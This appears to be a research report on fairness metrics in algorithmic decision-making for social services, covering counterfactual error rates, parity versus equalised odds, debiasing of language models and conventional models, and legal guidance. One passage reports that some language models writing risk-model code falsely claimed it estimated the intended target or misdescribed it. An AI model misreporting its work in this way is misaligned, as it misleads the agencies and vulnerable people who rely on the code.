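$$\varphi_i = \hat\mu_0(X_i) + \frac{1-D_i}{1-\hat\pi(X_i)}\left(Y_i-\hat\mu_0(X_i)\right), \qquad \widehat{TPR}^{\,0} = \frac{\sum_i \hat{Y}_i\,\varphi_i}{\sum_i \varphi_i}.$$

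The second term corrects the risk estimates with the outcomes of people on whom the agency did not act. If such a person had a 75% chance of action, the error in their risk estimate gets a weight of four, because they represent themselves and three similar people on whom the agency did act. The estimate is "doubly robust", meaning it approaches the true value if either of the two models is right. For a group's TPR, the sums include only that group. The corrections come from even fewer people than an ordinary TPR uses, which is why Wastvedt and colleagues designed their small-group method around counterfactual error rates.

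Coston and colleagues applied this approach to more than 30,000 calls to the child-protection hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They treated an investigation as the action and another referral within six months as the outcome. They could not use removal from home as the outcome because the county's data include it only for investigated cases. They trained one random forest on all calls and their observed outcomes, and another only on calls that the county had not investigated.

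The model trained on all calls looked better on observed outcomes, but it was worse by the doubly robust estimates and underestimated risk for both Black and white families. The model trained only on uninvestigated calls was well calibrated for both groups by the same estimates, but looked unfair by race on observed outcomes. Coston and colleagues attribute this to investigations, which were more common for Black families and reduced later referrals.

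They also checked which children the county later removed from home. If half of all calls were investigated, the model trained on all calls would have selected just over 50% of these children for investigation, and the other model would have selected 73%. The model trained on all calls ranked a removed child above a child who stayed at home only 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while the other model did so 62% of the time.

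This is good evidence that ignoring past decisions can make a model miss the cases where action mattered, but weaker evidence about harm to children. Removal is an agency decision, so the check assumes workers judge risk well. A further referral is also a proxy for harm, and it may become less likely after an investigation simply because callers know the agency is already involved.

There is little evidence from real data on how much the choice of outcome changes an equalised-odds audit. Coston and colleagues tested this only on simulated data, because error rates in Allegheny were already similar by race. Mishler and colleagues used the county's data and estimated counterfactual gaps of 2 ± 1 percentage points in false positive rates and 9 ± 8 points in false negative rates.

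Few methods deal with both a faulty proxy and past decisions. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) does so by allowing recording errors to differ between people who received help and people who did not. However, it assumes that these errors do not otherwise vary with a person's characteristics. If those characteristics include group membership, the assumption rules out the under-recording in group B, so an auditor would have to estimate the errors separately for each group.

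### Do language models account for past decisions?

An agency without a statistician may ask a chatbot to build its risk model. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether the resulting code would predict the risk if no action were taken or just the recorded outcome. They gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a description of the task, a list of variables and ten example rows, and asked for Python code with an explanation. The tasks concerned child-welfare screening, extra care for patients and job training. Each prompt had seven versions with different amounts of guidance, and each model answered every version 30 times, giving 9,240 responses. Another language model scored the responses. In one check, its judgements of the code matched an author's in 104 of 105 responses.

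The table shows how often the code used a suitable procedure. The first figure is for six models tested in August 2026, the second for five newer ones tested in September.

| Guidance in the prompt | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 23% | 0% / 2% | 20% / 78% |
| How decisions affect outcomes, and how the agency will use the predictions | 51% / 100% | 57% / 99% | 51% / 99% |
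| Target and main assumption in formal notation | 93% / 100% | 96% / 100% | 99% / 100% |
| Instruction to train only on people who received no intervention | 99% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

A plain description of the setting was enough for the newer models, so they could evidently do the analysis but often did not identify that the task called for it. Claude Opus 5.5 produced 24 of the 34 suitable child-welfare responses without guidance. The employment figure may be high partly because the data come from a job-training study that is famous in research on cause and effect.

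Without guidance, 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses (86 of 150) included an explanation that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but their code did not account for this. Of these 86 responses, 63 included an explicit warning that the code did not estimate the risk if no action were taken, but a reader who skipped the warning would still end up with the wrong model.

False assurances were rarer. Under the three prompts that described the setting in plain language, 8.1% of the older models' responses and 0.15% of the newer models' claimed to estimate the intended target when the code did not, or misdescribed the code. Even when the code was correct, the responses usually left out the assumptions it depends on. When the prompt told the models to train only on people without the intervention, only 2% of the older models' suitable responses and 21% of the newer models' stated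 any of the assumptions this requires.

Zhang and Coston tested models that write prediction code, not models that read a file and predict the outcome themselves. Their child-welfare records were synthetic, and they did not run the code or measure gaps between groups. The same fault can arise when a language model makes the prediction itself. Fine-tuning on all past cases teaches the model to predict what happened under the agency's old decisions. A zero-shot prompt that asks whether a child "will be removed" does not specify what the agency will do in the meantime. Restricting fine-tuning to cases without intervention would address the training problem under the same assumptions. An auditor would still have to estimate the error rates against $Y^0$, because the recorded outcomes of everyone the agency helped would remain misleading.

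## Can a language model be adjusted to close either gap, and what happens to the other?

Developers can narrow either gap, and in many experiments both narrowed together. This tends to continue until the remaining parity gap reflects only the groups' different base rates. Forcing parity beyond that point widens the gaps in error rates again. Nearly all the evidence on language models comes from benchmarks, such as census records turned into sentences, rather than case files. The studies from public services used conventional models.

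An adjustment can change the prompt, the training data, the training process or the finished predictions. An agency's options depend on its data and access, and above all on whether it may use a client's group when making the decision.

| Adjustment | What the agency needs to set it up | Use of the client's group at the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness instruction in the prompt | A sample of cases for testing the wording | Usually, because the instruction refers to a group stated in the prompt |
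| Examples chosen by group | Past cases, with recorded outcomes or the model's own guesses | Yes |
| Resampled or reweighted training data | Past cases with outcomes and groups, and a model it can train | Not required |
| Penalty or constraint during training | The same | Not required |
| Group-specific thresholds or random changes | Predictions, outcomes and groups for a sample of cases | Yes |
| Small classifier on top of a closed model | The model's probabilities, plus outcomes and groups for a sample | The language model guesses it from the file |

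### Prompts and examples

*Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests four adjustments for agencies with almost no outcome data. The first has a language model write a one-sentence fairness instruction and revise it over 100 rounds, using the selection rates from each round. The second adds examples of similar people of the same sex to each prompt, with a different share of positive examples for women and men, so a man and a woman with otherwise identical records get different prompts. The third, soft prompting, trains 50 numerical tokens that are placed before the question, with a penalty on the parity gap. This requires access to the model's internals. The fourth has the model predict for 40 people at once and change some answers if the selection rates of women and men differ by more than 15 percentage points.

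All four aim at parity, but Cherepanova's team also measured equalised odds. The table shows some of the results before and after adjustment, as ratios between women and men, where 1 means equality.

| Data and model | Adjustment | Accuracy | Parity ratio | Equalised-odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance, Mistral 7B | Instruction | 67% → 66% | 0.49 → 0.94 | 0.26 → 0.88 |
| 1994 census income, Mixtral 8x7B | Examples | 79% → 76% | 0.51 → 0.91 | 0.57 → 0.81 |
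| 1994 census income, Claude Sonnet | Revised answers | 79% → 73% | 0.50 → 0.98 | 0.57 → 0.74 |
| 1994 census income, Llama 3 8B | Instruction | 77% → 77% | 0.78 → 0.94 | 0.90 → 0.79 |
| 2018 census income, Mistral 7B | Examples | 76% → 76% | 0.86 → 0.99 | 0.89 → 0.59 |

The published results for the first three adjustments cover 32 combinations of model, dataset and method. The parity ratio rose in 31 of them, and the equalised-odds ratio also rose in 21 of those 31. The equalised-odds ratio fell in only one of the 21 cases where it started below 0.8, but in nine of the 11 where it started at 0.89 or higher. Part of this pattern is inevitable because a ratio near 1 has little room to rise, but it also fits the idea that the two metrics conflict mainly after the error gaps have closed.

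The parity figures are probably too favourable, because Cherepanova and colleagues picked the best prompts by their parity on the test set itself. They also had only 50 labelled cases for checking accuracy. Simple handwritten instructions, such as telling the model to ignore sex, helped some models and not others, so an agency would have to test the wording again whenever it changed models.

A prompt can also define a fairness metric. In *Few-Shot Fairness*, Chhikara, Vedula and colleagues (2024) defined parity, equal opportunity or equalised odds in the prompt and asked the model about 12 people at a time, so that it could compare the groups. They shuffled each batch five times and took a majority vote, because a person's place in the list can affect the model's answer. In all 72 comparisons, group fairness was better with a definition in the prompt than without one, generally with some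 loss of accuracy.

This result provides little evidence about equalised odds, because Chhikara and colleagues scored every prompt on parity alone. A batch passed if the groups' selection rates differed by no more than 20 percentage points, or one person in groups of six. Each batch also contained three people from every combination of group and outcome, which made the base rates equal and removed the conflict between the metrics. No agency could build such batches for new clients, because their outcomes are still unknown. For the same reason, a model told to equalise true positive rates cannot check whether it has done so.

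### Training data and fine-tuning

An agency that can train its own model can first change the data. Resampling repeats some past cases and drops others, and reweighting gets a similar effect by making some cases count more. A standard formula gives each person in group $a$ with outcome $y$ the weight

$$w(a,y) = \frac{P(A=a)\,P(Y=y)}{P(A=a,\,Y=y)}.$$

In the invented agency, a housed client from group B gets a weight of (1/3 × 1/3) / (20/300) = 1.67, and a housed client from group A gets 0.83. Clients who were not housed get 0.83 in group B and 1.11 in group A. The weighted base rate is then one third in both groups, so the model no longer learns that group A gets housing more often. The weights push predictions towards parity but do not control error rates, and the real base rates of future clients still differ.

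Results for language models have been mixed. Cherepanova and colleagues report that earlier tests of fine-tuning on resampled data had limited success, and in the housing audit neither different data splits nor prompts without protected attributes helped consistently. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had more success changing the data in another way in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on records of criminal defendants to predict who would not reoffend. Ordinary fine-tuning left a parity gap of 43.2 points by race and a TPR gap of 61.8. Correlation tuning, which alters the correlations involving race in the training data before fine-tuning, reduced the gaps to 11.7 and 5.1 points. The model's F1 score, a measure of predictive quality, barely changed (0.670 to 0.664).

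On census incomes, the same method reduced the parity gap between men and women only from 16.8 points to 16.1. Another method, LTDD, removes the parts of each field that a linear regression associates with the protected attribute. It cut the gap to 1.7 points, but mostly because the fine-tuned model had nearly stopped distinguishing between people. The model's correct-prediction rate, averaged over high and low earners, was 57%, and a model that gives everyone the same answer scores 50%.

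### Changing the finished predictions

Hardt, Price and Srebro's correction adjusts a model's predictions using different rules for each group, without changing the model itself. It needs only predicted labels from the model, so it also works for a language model that returns no probabilities. In the invented agency, group A has a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 20%, while group B has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 10%.

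1. Work out which rates each group can reach. Turning some positive predictions into negatives at random lowers a group's TPR and FPR in proportion. Turning some negatives into positives raises both towards 100%.
2. Find the combinations of TPR and FPR that both groups can reach.
3. Choose the combination with the fewest expected errors. For this agency it is a TPR of 63.0% and an FPR of 16.8%.
4. Apply the changes. The agency turns 16% of group A's positive predictions into negatives and 7.6% of group B's negative predictions into positives, choosing the people at random.

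Equalised odds then holds on average, and the parity gap falls from 22 points to 9.2, which is the remaining base-rate term. The expected number of errors rises from 60 to about 71. Group A loses about ten correct predictions of housing, while group B gains fewer than one correct prediction and about five wrong ones. The error rates match mainly because group A's predictions got worse. Two clients with identical files can also receive different answers.

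An agency needs less randomness if it has the model's scores. For equal opportunity, it picks a threshold for each group that gives the same TPR. Equalised odds also requires the same FPR, which a single threshold per group may not achieve if the model ranks people in one group more accurately than people in the other. The agency then sets two thresholds for the group ranked more accurately. People above the upper threshold receive a positive prediction, people below the lower one receive a negative prediction, and people in between are assigned a prediction at random, with a fixed probability of a positive one.

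Xian and colleagues offer a method for closed commercial models that does not need the client's recorded group at the decision. They treat the language model as a source of features and train a small classifier on them. For census incomes, the steps are these:

1. Ask the model how likely it is that the person earns more than $50,000.
2. Ask for the probability of each race, first supposing that the person earns more and then supposing that they earn less.
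3. Multiply the answers to get a probability for every combination of race and income. With five racial categories, this gives ten numbers per person.
4. Calibrate these numbers on cases with known race and income, then train the small classifier on them under parity, equal opportunity or equalised odds.

The guesses about race let the classifier estimate how each decision affects each group's rate. If someone has an 80% chance of belonging to group B, selecting them adds 0.8 to the expected number of people selected from group B.

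Xian and colleagues tested GPT-4o and three open models on five datasets, two of them text. For statistical parity, true positive rates, false positive rates and equalised odds, the small classifiers generally lost less accuracy for a given reduction in the targeted gap than a simple mixture of the original model and one constant answer. With fewer than 1,000 training cases from the census data, they also did better on parity and equalised odds than classifiers trained on the raw fields. With more data, they levelled off and the classifiers trained on the raw fields did better. The results for true positive rates varied too much to compare. The team judged each classifier by the criterion it was trained for, so the experiments do not show what closing one gap did to the other.

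Leaving out the guesses about group membership usually made the results worse. It made no difference for criminal defendants, whose race the model could not guess well (66% balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%), or for short biographies, where the occupation predictions already revealed the person's sex. Case notes full of pronouns probably resemble the biographies. An agency that removes gender from the form and then uses this method would still make decisions that depend on gender, through the model's guess.

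### Language models against conventional methods

Li and colleagues compared eight adjustments of conventional models with eight ways of choosing or altering the examples in a language model's prompt. They used three public datasets, on census income, reoffending and credit default, and compared groups by sex, race or age in six tasks. The table shows the results by sex on the census data. The FPR gaps were calculated from the published TPR gaps and averages of the TPR and FPR gaps.

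| Model and adjustment | Accuracy | Parity gap | TPR gap | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, none | 84.9% | 18.1 | 9.6 | 7.6 |
| Conventional, adversarial training | 84.1% | 4.8 | 21.8 | 1.6 |
| Conventional, correlation tuning | 84.5% | 13.3 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Conventional, equalised-odds correction | 82.6% | 10.5 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot | 76.8% | 26.2 | 17.9 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, examples from a fairness search | 81.7% | 8.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
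| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 87.1% | 16.8 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Adversarial training works like the penalty that Zhao and Gordon used, except that the second model infers a person's group from the predictions. It reduced the parity gap from 18.1 points to 4.8 but more than doubled the TPR gap. The published gaps don't show which group is favoured, but the base rates suggest an answer. High incomes are about 20 points more common among men, and after adversarial training the TPR and FPR were about 48 points apart, so the base-rate term was roughly 9.4 points. The parity gap could fall below 9.4 only if errors now favoured women. A TPR about 22 points higher for women accounts for almost exactly the 4.6-point difference.

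The equalised-odds correction, which works on the same principle as Hardt, Price and Srebro's, closed most of the error gaps but left a parity gap of 10.5 points, close to the base-rate term.

The methods usually didn't widen either gap by much. Five of the eight conventional methods, including correlation tuning and the equalised-odds correction, reduced the parity gap, the TPR gap and the average of the TPR and FPR gaps in all six tasks, though some reductions were tiny. Correlation tuning never lowered accuracy by more than half a point. The equalised-odds correction lowered it by about four points on the reoffending data, where the models were already weak.

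Across all six tasks, the conventional methods left gaps about half the size of those left by the prompt-based methods and were 11% more accurate in relative terms. They still did better on the census data when the team replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5 and three other newer models. Fine-tuning removed most of the difference. On the census data, the fine-tuned model was more accurate than the conventional ones and had smaller gaps before any adjustment. Li and colleagues found no statistically significant advantage in fairness for fine-tuning over the adjusted conventional methods. Fine-tuning cost only about $8 per task and method. These results give good reason to doubt that prompting is a remedy, but weaker reason to avoid language models. The comparison also covers only tabular data, where a language model's ability to read notes doesn't help.

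Li and colleagues' most useful finding for auditors is that the choice of test set can change the measured gaps. Earlier studies of prompting had often tested on equal numbers of people from each group and outcome. When Li and colleagues switched from such a balanced sample to a random one, the average parity gap by sex rose from 7.4 points to 16.2, while the TPR gap hardly moved (9.3 to 8.9). The balanced sample, like the batches in *Few-Shot Fairness*, had equal base rates across groups, so base rates did not contribute to the parity gap. By race, the TPR gap rose too, from 9.0 points to 17.2, though chance may explain part of that rise because a random sample of 512 people contains few high earners who are not white.

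### Trials in public services

The test closest to social services comes from New Zealand. In *Potential Unfairness Associated with the Development of Predictive Risk Models*, Barmomanesh (2025) used national records to predict whether a child reported to child protection would have a further care and protection event within four years. The unadjusted model, a logistic regression, selected far more Māori children than others for intake (further intervention). Barmomanesh then retrained it with constraints on both parity and equalised odds. The table gives the results for 16,233 test cases before and after retraining.

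| Rate | Māori children | Other children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 77.1% → 69.0% | 48.2% → 58.6% | 28.9 → 10.4 |
| TPR | 85.7% → 79.0% | 63.9% → 73.7% | 21.8 → 5.3 |
| FPR | 62.0% → 51.6% | 31.8% → 43.0% | 30.2 → 8.6 |

All three gaps fell by well over half, while accuracy fell only from 67.3% to 66.8%. The published rates imply base rates of about 64% for Māori children and 51% for others. Because the model separated the two outcomes poorly, this difference in base rates accounted for only about 3.5 points of the parity gap. Differences in error rates accounted for the other 25 points, so all three gaps could fall together. The improvement largely held up on 53,997 children from the following year.

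The constraints moved errors between groups, so the model now misses more Māori children who go on to have an event and wrongly selects more children from other groups. Among Pacific children, whom the constraints treated as part of the non-Māori group, the TPR rose from 67% to 77% and the FPR from 44% to 56%. Those 12 extra wrongful selections for every 100 children without a later event are a real harm if families experience intake as a threat, though Barmomanesh sees no negative effect on Pacific children. Calibration also got worse, so the same risk score now corresponds to different observed rates for Māori and other children.

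Many agencies buy their models and cannot retrain them. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation with records from an Ontario college. They built a conventional model that predicts which new students will complete their programme, treated it as a vendor's closed product, and applied six corrections to its outputs. A positive prediction means the student should succeed, so a false positive is a struggling student whom no adviser contacts.

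One correction set a separate threshold for each group so that about half of every group received a positive prediction. It cut the parity gap between international and domestic students from 16.0 points to 3.4. The TPR gap rose from 6.0 points to 12.9 and reversed direction, because the TPR fell from 98% to 50% for international students and from 92% to 63% for domestic students. The same correction, applied to gender, almost completely closed both the parity gap and the FPR gap but left the TPR gap about the same size. Either way, advisers would have had to contact about half of all students, far more than the college could manage.

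Another correction, called MBS, narrowed every gap between women and men. The TPR gap fell from 3.5 points to 0.3, the parity gap from 10.8 to 4.9 and the FPR gap from 15.5 to 10.3. It did so by predicting success for nearly everyone. This raised the FPR from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men, and left most struggling students off the advisers' lists. McConvey and colleagues call such corrections "fairness theatre", meaning that they improve the metrics while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse.

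Two corrections raised the parity gap by residency from 16.0 points to between 20 and 21. Both treated the smallest group as disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for a larger share of them. When the researchers instead chose the group with the lower selection rate, one correction narrowed the gap to 8.6 points and the other changed nothing. The exact figures come from a replica and may not carry over to a vendor's system, but any agency could make the same mistake about which group to favour.

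Amsterdam built Smart Check, a conventional model, to flag welfare applications for investigation. According to a 2025 joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, an early version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The city reweighted the training data, and the difference largely disappeared in tests. In the live pilot in 2023, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often, and the city abandoned the project. Reweighting had balanced the past cases but could not guarantee equal error rates among new applicants.

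## Which metric fits which decision?

A metric fits a decision when a difference between groups on that metric corresponds to a harm the agency wants to prevent. The choice depends on what happens to the people selected, since the same kind of prediction can be used to offer people a flat or to investigate them. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, Weerts (2026) reports interviews with 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sector about how they choose. Some used the Aequitas fairness tree to choose a metric by answering a few questions, such as whether the intervention punishes people or helps them. Others first wrote down in plain language who could be harmed and how, and then looked for a rate that measured that harm. Weerts is wary of the tree because an agency still has to explain why the metric suits its own case.

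### The case for and against each metric

Statistical parity compares selection rates between groups, counting everyone in each group. A variant, conditional parity, compares only people who share a feature that the agency accepts as a reason for selection, such as a vulnerability score. Weerts points out that equalised odds is conditional parity with the recorded outcome as the condition. Choosing a metric therefore means deciding which differences between groups may justify different selection rates.

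Statistical parity requires equal selection rates across groups. That suits decisions where access is itself the aim, such as whom to invite to a drop-in service, or where the recorded outcomes are too unreliable to justify different rates. The best objection is that a policy can satisfy parity while passing over people in greater need. Jo, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems*, give the example of homeless people in Los Angeles, whom the VI-SPDAT questionnaire scores from 0 to 17 for vulnerability. An agency could house the same share of every racial group and still choose the least vulnerable people in each. Conditional parity, which compares groups at the same score, would expose a policy that treated people with equal scores differently by race, but it wouldn't reveal whether the questionnaire understates one group's need.

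Equal opportunity suits decisions about allocating scarce help to people who need it. Weerts describes an agency that uses an algorithm to find people who are missing out on a benefit. An eligible person whom the algorithm overlooks loses money, whereas an ineligible person whom it selects only takes up some of a caseworker's time. The agency therefore cares most about equal true positive rates (TPRs). However, the metric does not measure how often the model selects people wrongly. This matters little when a false positive takes a few minutes of staff time, but much more when it uses up a place or leads to a home visit from an investigator.

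Equal false positive rates (FPRs) matter most in that last case. In an invented example from Weerts, an agency checks 40% of men and 20% of women for breaking a rule. It checks 60% of the men and 50% of the women who broke the rule, and 10% of the men and 10% of the women who did not. These rates imply that 60% of the men and 25% of the women broke the rule. Innocent men and women run the same risk of a check, which is a good reason to call the selection fair. However, equal FPRs don't protect people whom the agency should have found, and they mean little if the agency decides too readily that someone broke the rule. Weerts notes that people whose first language is not Dutch may make more mistakes on a form. If the agency records those mistakes as fraud, they count as correct detections and do not raise the FPR.

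### A housing place, an investigation and a fraud check

Equal opportunity is the natural starting point for allocating a housing place, provided that the predicted outcome is need. A model that predicts who will eventually get housing, like the ones Lee and colleagues tested, does not predict need, because the people most likely to get housing may be the ones who can manage without a place. The agency should compare true positive rates among people who would stay homeless without help, which requires the kind of estimate that Coston and colleagues made for child protection.

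The agency also has to check who actually receives housing, because a model could satisfy every metric in an audit of its predictions while the places still went disproportionately to white clients. Caseworkers in Los Angeles told researchers about Black clients whom the system had recommended for housing but no landlord would accept. Jo and colleagues propose a check for this, "equalized faithfulness", which compares how often people in each group receive something other than what the system recommended.

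Child-protection investigations are the clearest case for equalised odds, because both kinds of error can do serious harm. A false negative may leave a child in danger, and a false positive puts a family through an unnecessary investigation. The audit should also include selection rates, because the usual recorded outcome, removal from home, is the agency's own decision.

If the agency can't close both error gaps, it has to weigh them against each other, and gaps of the same size affect very different numbers of children. In the American county that Field and colleagues studied, about 15% of the children in the test data were later removed. At that base rate, a one-point rise in a group's FPR means 8.5 more unnecessary investigations per 1,000 children, while a one-point fall in its TPR means 1.5 more missed removals. How many unnecessary investigations are acceptable to find one more child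 in danger is a value judgement. If the agency applies the same answer to every family, and its risk scores mean the same thing in every group, it will use one risk threshold for everyone. Error rates will then generally differ between groups in which risk is distributed differently. This is a serious argument against insisting on equalised odds, but it depends on trustworthy scores, which are scarce in child protection.

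For a benefit-fraud check, the FPR matters most, since most people who are checked have done nothing wrong and a check can be intrusive. But an agency knows who committed fraud only among people it has checked, so it cannot estimate error rates reliably without further assumptions or a random sample of claims. Weerts's interviewees gave several reasons for not drawing such a sample, including that inspectors dislike checking claims that are almost certainly in order and that, where fraud is rare, a sample has to be very large to contain any.

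Rare fraud also has an advantage that makes the problem smaller than it looks. The selection-rate formula from the incompatibility theorem can be rearranged as

$$q - FPR = p\,(TPR - FPR),$$

where $q$ is a group's selection rate and $p$ its rate of fraud. The term in brackets cannot exceed 1, so the selection rate and the FPR are never further apart than the rate of fraud. Suppose an agency checks 10% of one group and 5% of another, and is confident that at most 2% of either commits fraud. The first group's FPR must be at least 8%, and the second group's can be barely above 5%. The agency then knows that innocent people in the first group face more checks, without having a single recorded outcome. For rare violations, parity is a good substitute for equal FPRs. In Weerts's example, where most of the men had broken the rule, it is a poor one.

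### What limited places change

With a fixed number of places, an agency cannot raise one group's TPR without taking places from someone else. Suppose it has 30 places for 300 clients, 200 in group A and 100 in group B, and 60 people in each group need one. Even if a model identifies need perfectly, the agency still has to choose between statistical parity, which gives 20 places to group A and 10 to group B, and equalised odds, which gives 15 to each.

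| | Places, A / B | Selection rate, A / B | People in need who get a place, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 20 / 10 | 10% / 10% | 33% / 17% |
| Equal opportunity | 15 / 15 | 7.5% / 15% | 25% / 25% |

In both rows, every place goes to someone in need, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them. Under parity, a person in need is twice as likely to get a place in group A as in group B, because need is less common in group A. That would be hard to defend to the people in group B, although an agency that distrusted its own records of need might still prefer parity.

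Scarcity also weakens the main argument for ignoring false positives. If the model gives six of the 30 places to people in group A who do not need one, the agency can still satisfy equal opportunity by dividing the other 24 equally. The TPR then falls from 25% to 20% in both groups, because six people in need have lost their places. An agency that rations help should therefore report the TPR itself as well as the gap between groups. It should also check the ratio between the groups' selection rates, which can grow quickly as places run out.

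Fixed cut-offs on a score don't solve the problem. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues, 2023) describes the rules that many American communities have used with the VI-SPDAT. A score of 8 or more gave priority for permanent supportive housing, 4 to 7 led to a short-term rent subsidy, and anything lower led to services only. Nobody had based these cut-offs on the number of places or on evidence about which help worked for whom, so more people could qualify for supportive housing than the city could house. In 2022 Los Angeles County had over 69,000 homeless people and about 30,000 permanent housing units, according to Jo and colleagues. Who waits then depends on something other than the score, which an audit of the score alone will not find.

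### Equal places, unequal results

Statistical parity and equalised odds both stop at the decision. Neither measures whether the people selected did better afterwards. Jo and colleagues show that fairness in allocation and fairness in results usually conflict. Let $u$ be the share of a group who would stay out of homelessness without a place, $h$ the share who get one, and $b$ the average amount by which a place raises that chance for the people who get it. The group's success rate is $u + hb$. If both groups have the same $h$, their success rates are equal only if

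$$h\,(b_B - b_A) = u_A - u_B.$$

So the group that starts out worse off has to benefit more from each place, by exactly enough to close the gap. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B would manage without help, and a quarter of each group gets a place, then a place has to raise a recipient's chance of managing by 80 percentage points more in group B than in group A. Jo and colleagues write the condition with the average benefit over the whole group, which is correct if the people who get places benefit as much on average as the rest, as in a lottery. Either way, the agency controls only $h$ and, to some extent, who gets the places.

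Giving priority by vulnerability doesn't remove the conflict, even if the score is perfectly calibrated. In an invented example, groups A and B are the same size. In both groups, 20% of people with high vulnerability scores and 80% of people with low scores stay out of homelessness without a place. A place raises the rate for people with high scores to 60%. A quarter of group A and half of group B have high scores, and only people with high scores get places.

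| How the agency shares the places | Housed, A / B | Stay out of homelessness, A / B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No places | 0% / 0% | 65% / 50% | 15 |
| Equal shares for each group | 18.75% / 18.75% | 72.5% / 57.5% | 15 |
| Half of the people with high scores | 12.5% / 25% | 70% / 60% | 10 |
| Every place to group B | 0% / 37.5% | 65% / 65% | 0 |

The last three rows use the same number of places and keep the same number of people out of homelessness. Equal shares leave the original gap between the groups unchanged. Priority by score narrows it by a third, because group B has more vulnerable people. Only the allocation in the last row closes it, and to do that the agency must refuse everyone in group A, including people just as vulnerable as those it houses. Even with enough places for everyone with a high score, the gap would still be 5 points, because high scorers who get a place are still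 more likely to end up homeless than people with low scores.

Jo and colleagues prove that a policy based on both vulnerability and estimates of how much each person would benefit can make the outcome gap at least as small as a policy based on vulnerability alone can, and sometimes smaller. However, the most vulnerable people may no longer come first. Using group membership directly can narrow the gap further, but the law usually prohibits it. The proofs assume that a place never makes anyone worse off on average and that the agency cannot improve the help it gives. The second assumption deserves more attention, because better support after a move might do more for group B than any reallocation.

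In Los Angeles, a 2018 report by a committee of the county's homelessness authority found that Black people made up 9% of the population and 40% of homeless people. Its main finding on housing, as Tang and colleagues summarise it, was that the system allocated housing at equal rates across racial groups, but Black residents in permanent supportive housing returned to homelessness more often than others. The system would have passed an audit of selection rates, and could also have passed an audit of error rates, because the problem may have arisen after people moved in. The figures don't show the cause. Discrimination by landlords, poorer housing and greater need on arrival would each call for a different remedy, and only greater need would be a reason to change who gets a place.

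Whether an allocation meets parity also depends on the comparison group. Based on the population figures, if Black people receive 40% of the places, that matches their share of homeless people but is more than four times their share of residents. For a housing programme, homeless people are clearly the right comparison group. The right group is less obvious for a child-protection hotline, where it could be all children in the county or only those reported to the hotline.

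Requiring one kind of fairness may reduce the overall benefit only slightly. Tang and colleagues designed a policy that puts each person on the waiting list for the type of help with the greatest expected benefit to them, after subtracting an amount that reflects how scarce that help is. Using historical records from Los Angeles rather than a trial, they estimate that the policy would have improved the rate of exit from homelessness by 5.16%, or about 500 people a year. Requiring racial parity in either allocation or outcomes lost very little of this estimated improvement. They imposed only one of these requirements at a time, so the result does not contradict Jo and colleagues.

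Even an agency that cares only about results has to decide what to compare them with. *Trade-offs Between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues, 2022) compares each household's result with the worst and the best it could have expected from the available services. The data cover 3,375 homeless households in an American metropolitan area, each given emergency shelter, transitional housing or a short-term rent subsidy. An earlier statistical model had estimated each household's chance of staying out of the homelessness system for two years under each service.

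Households without children gained 1.3 percentage points more over their worst option than households with children did, but fell 1.6 points further short of their best. The allocation therefore favoured them by the first measure and disadvantaged them by the second. This happened because the choice of service made more difference to them. Their best and worst options were 7 points apart on average, compared with 4 for households with children. A household's gain over its worst option plus its shortfall from its best always equals the gap between the two, so when that gap differs between groups, equal gains mean unequal shortfalls. Black men likewise gained 2 points more over their worst option than white men did, and fell 0.9 points further short of their best.

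These modelled differences are one or two points, so they show that a fairness verdict can change, but not that anyone suffered a large injustice. Transitional housing was the best option for 85% of households without children, and the rent subsidy was best for 67% of households with children. A metric that counts both as the same positive outcome, "housed", doesn't measure whether households got the help that works for them.

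### What law and official guidance ask for

None of the rules below requires equalised odds. The rule closest to a numerical test is in the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' *Toetsingskader Risicoprofilering* (2025), which sets out how discrimination law applies when an authority selects people for checks without concrete suspicion. The framework covers race and nationality, and it applies whether an algorithm or an official makes the selection, so it would cover a language model that picks out files. A profile with apparently neutral criteria makes an indirect distinction if it gives people of a certain ethnicity or nationality a higher chance of being checked than random sampling would.

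That is a test of selection rates, equivalent to statistical parity. Bargh and colleagues object that the framework does not explicitly mention false positives or false negatives. In Weerts's example, if the two groups were ethnic groups instead of men and women, one group's higher rate of checks would count as a distinction, although innocent people in both groups faced the same risk.

But failing the test does not make a profile unlawful. The authority may still justify the distinction, and it has to pass four steps:

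1. The profile must serve a legitimate aim.
2. It must find more violations than random checks would.
3. There must be no reasonable alternative that affects the groups less unequally, even if the alternative costs slightly more or works slightly less well.
4. The benefits must outweigh the harm, taking into account how intrusive the check is, how unequally it falls and whether it stigmatises a group.

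The framework does not use recorded outcomes until its second step, and then as an overall hit rate rather than as error rates by group. Bargh and colleagues are therefore right about the first half of the test, but the framework as a whole is less crude than a demand for parity. The second step also gives authorities a reason to run random checks, which would supply the unbiased outcomes needed to estimate FPRs. The framework forbids any direct use of race in a profile, which would probably rule out separate thresholds by ethnicity, and it requires periodic statistical checks for unequal effects.

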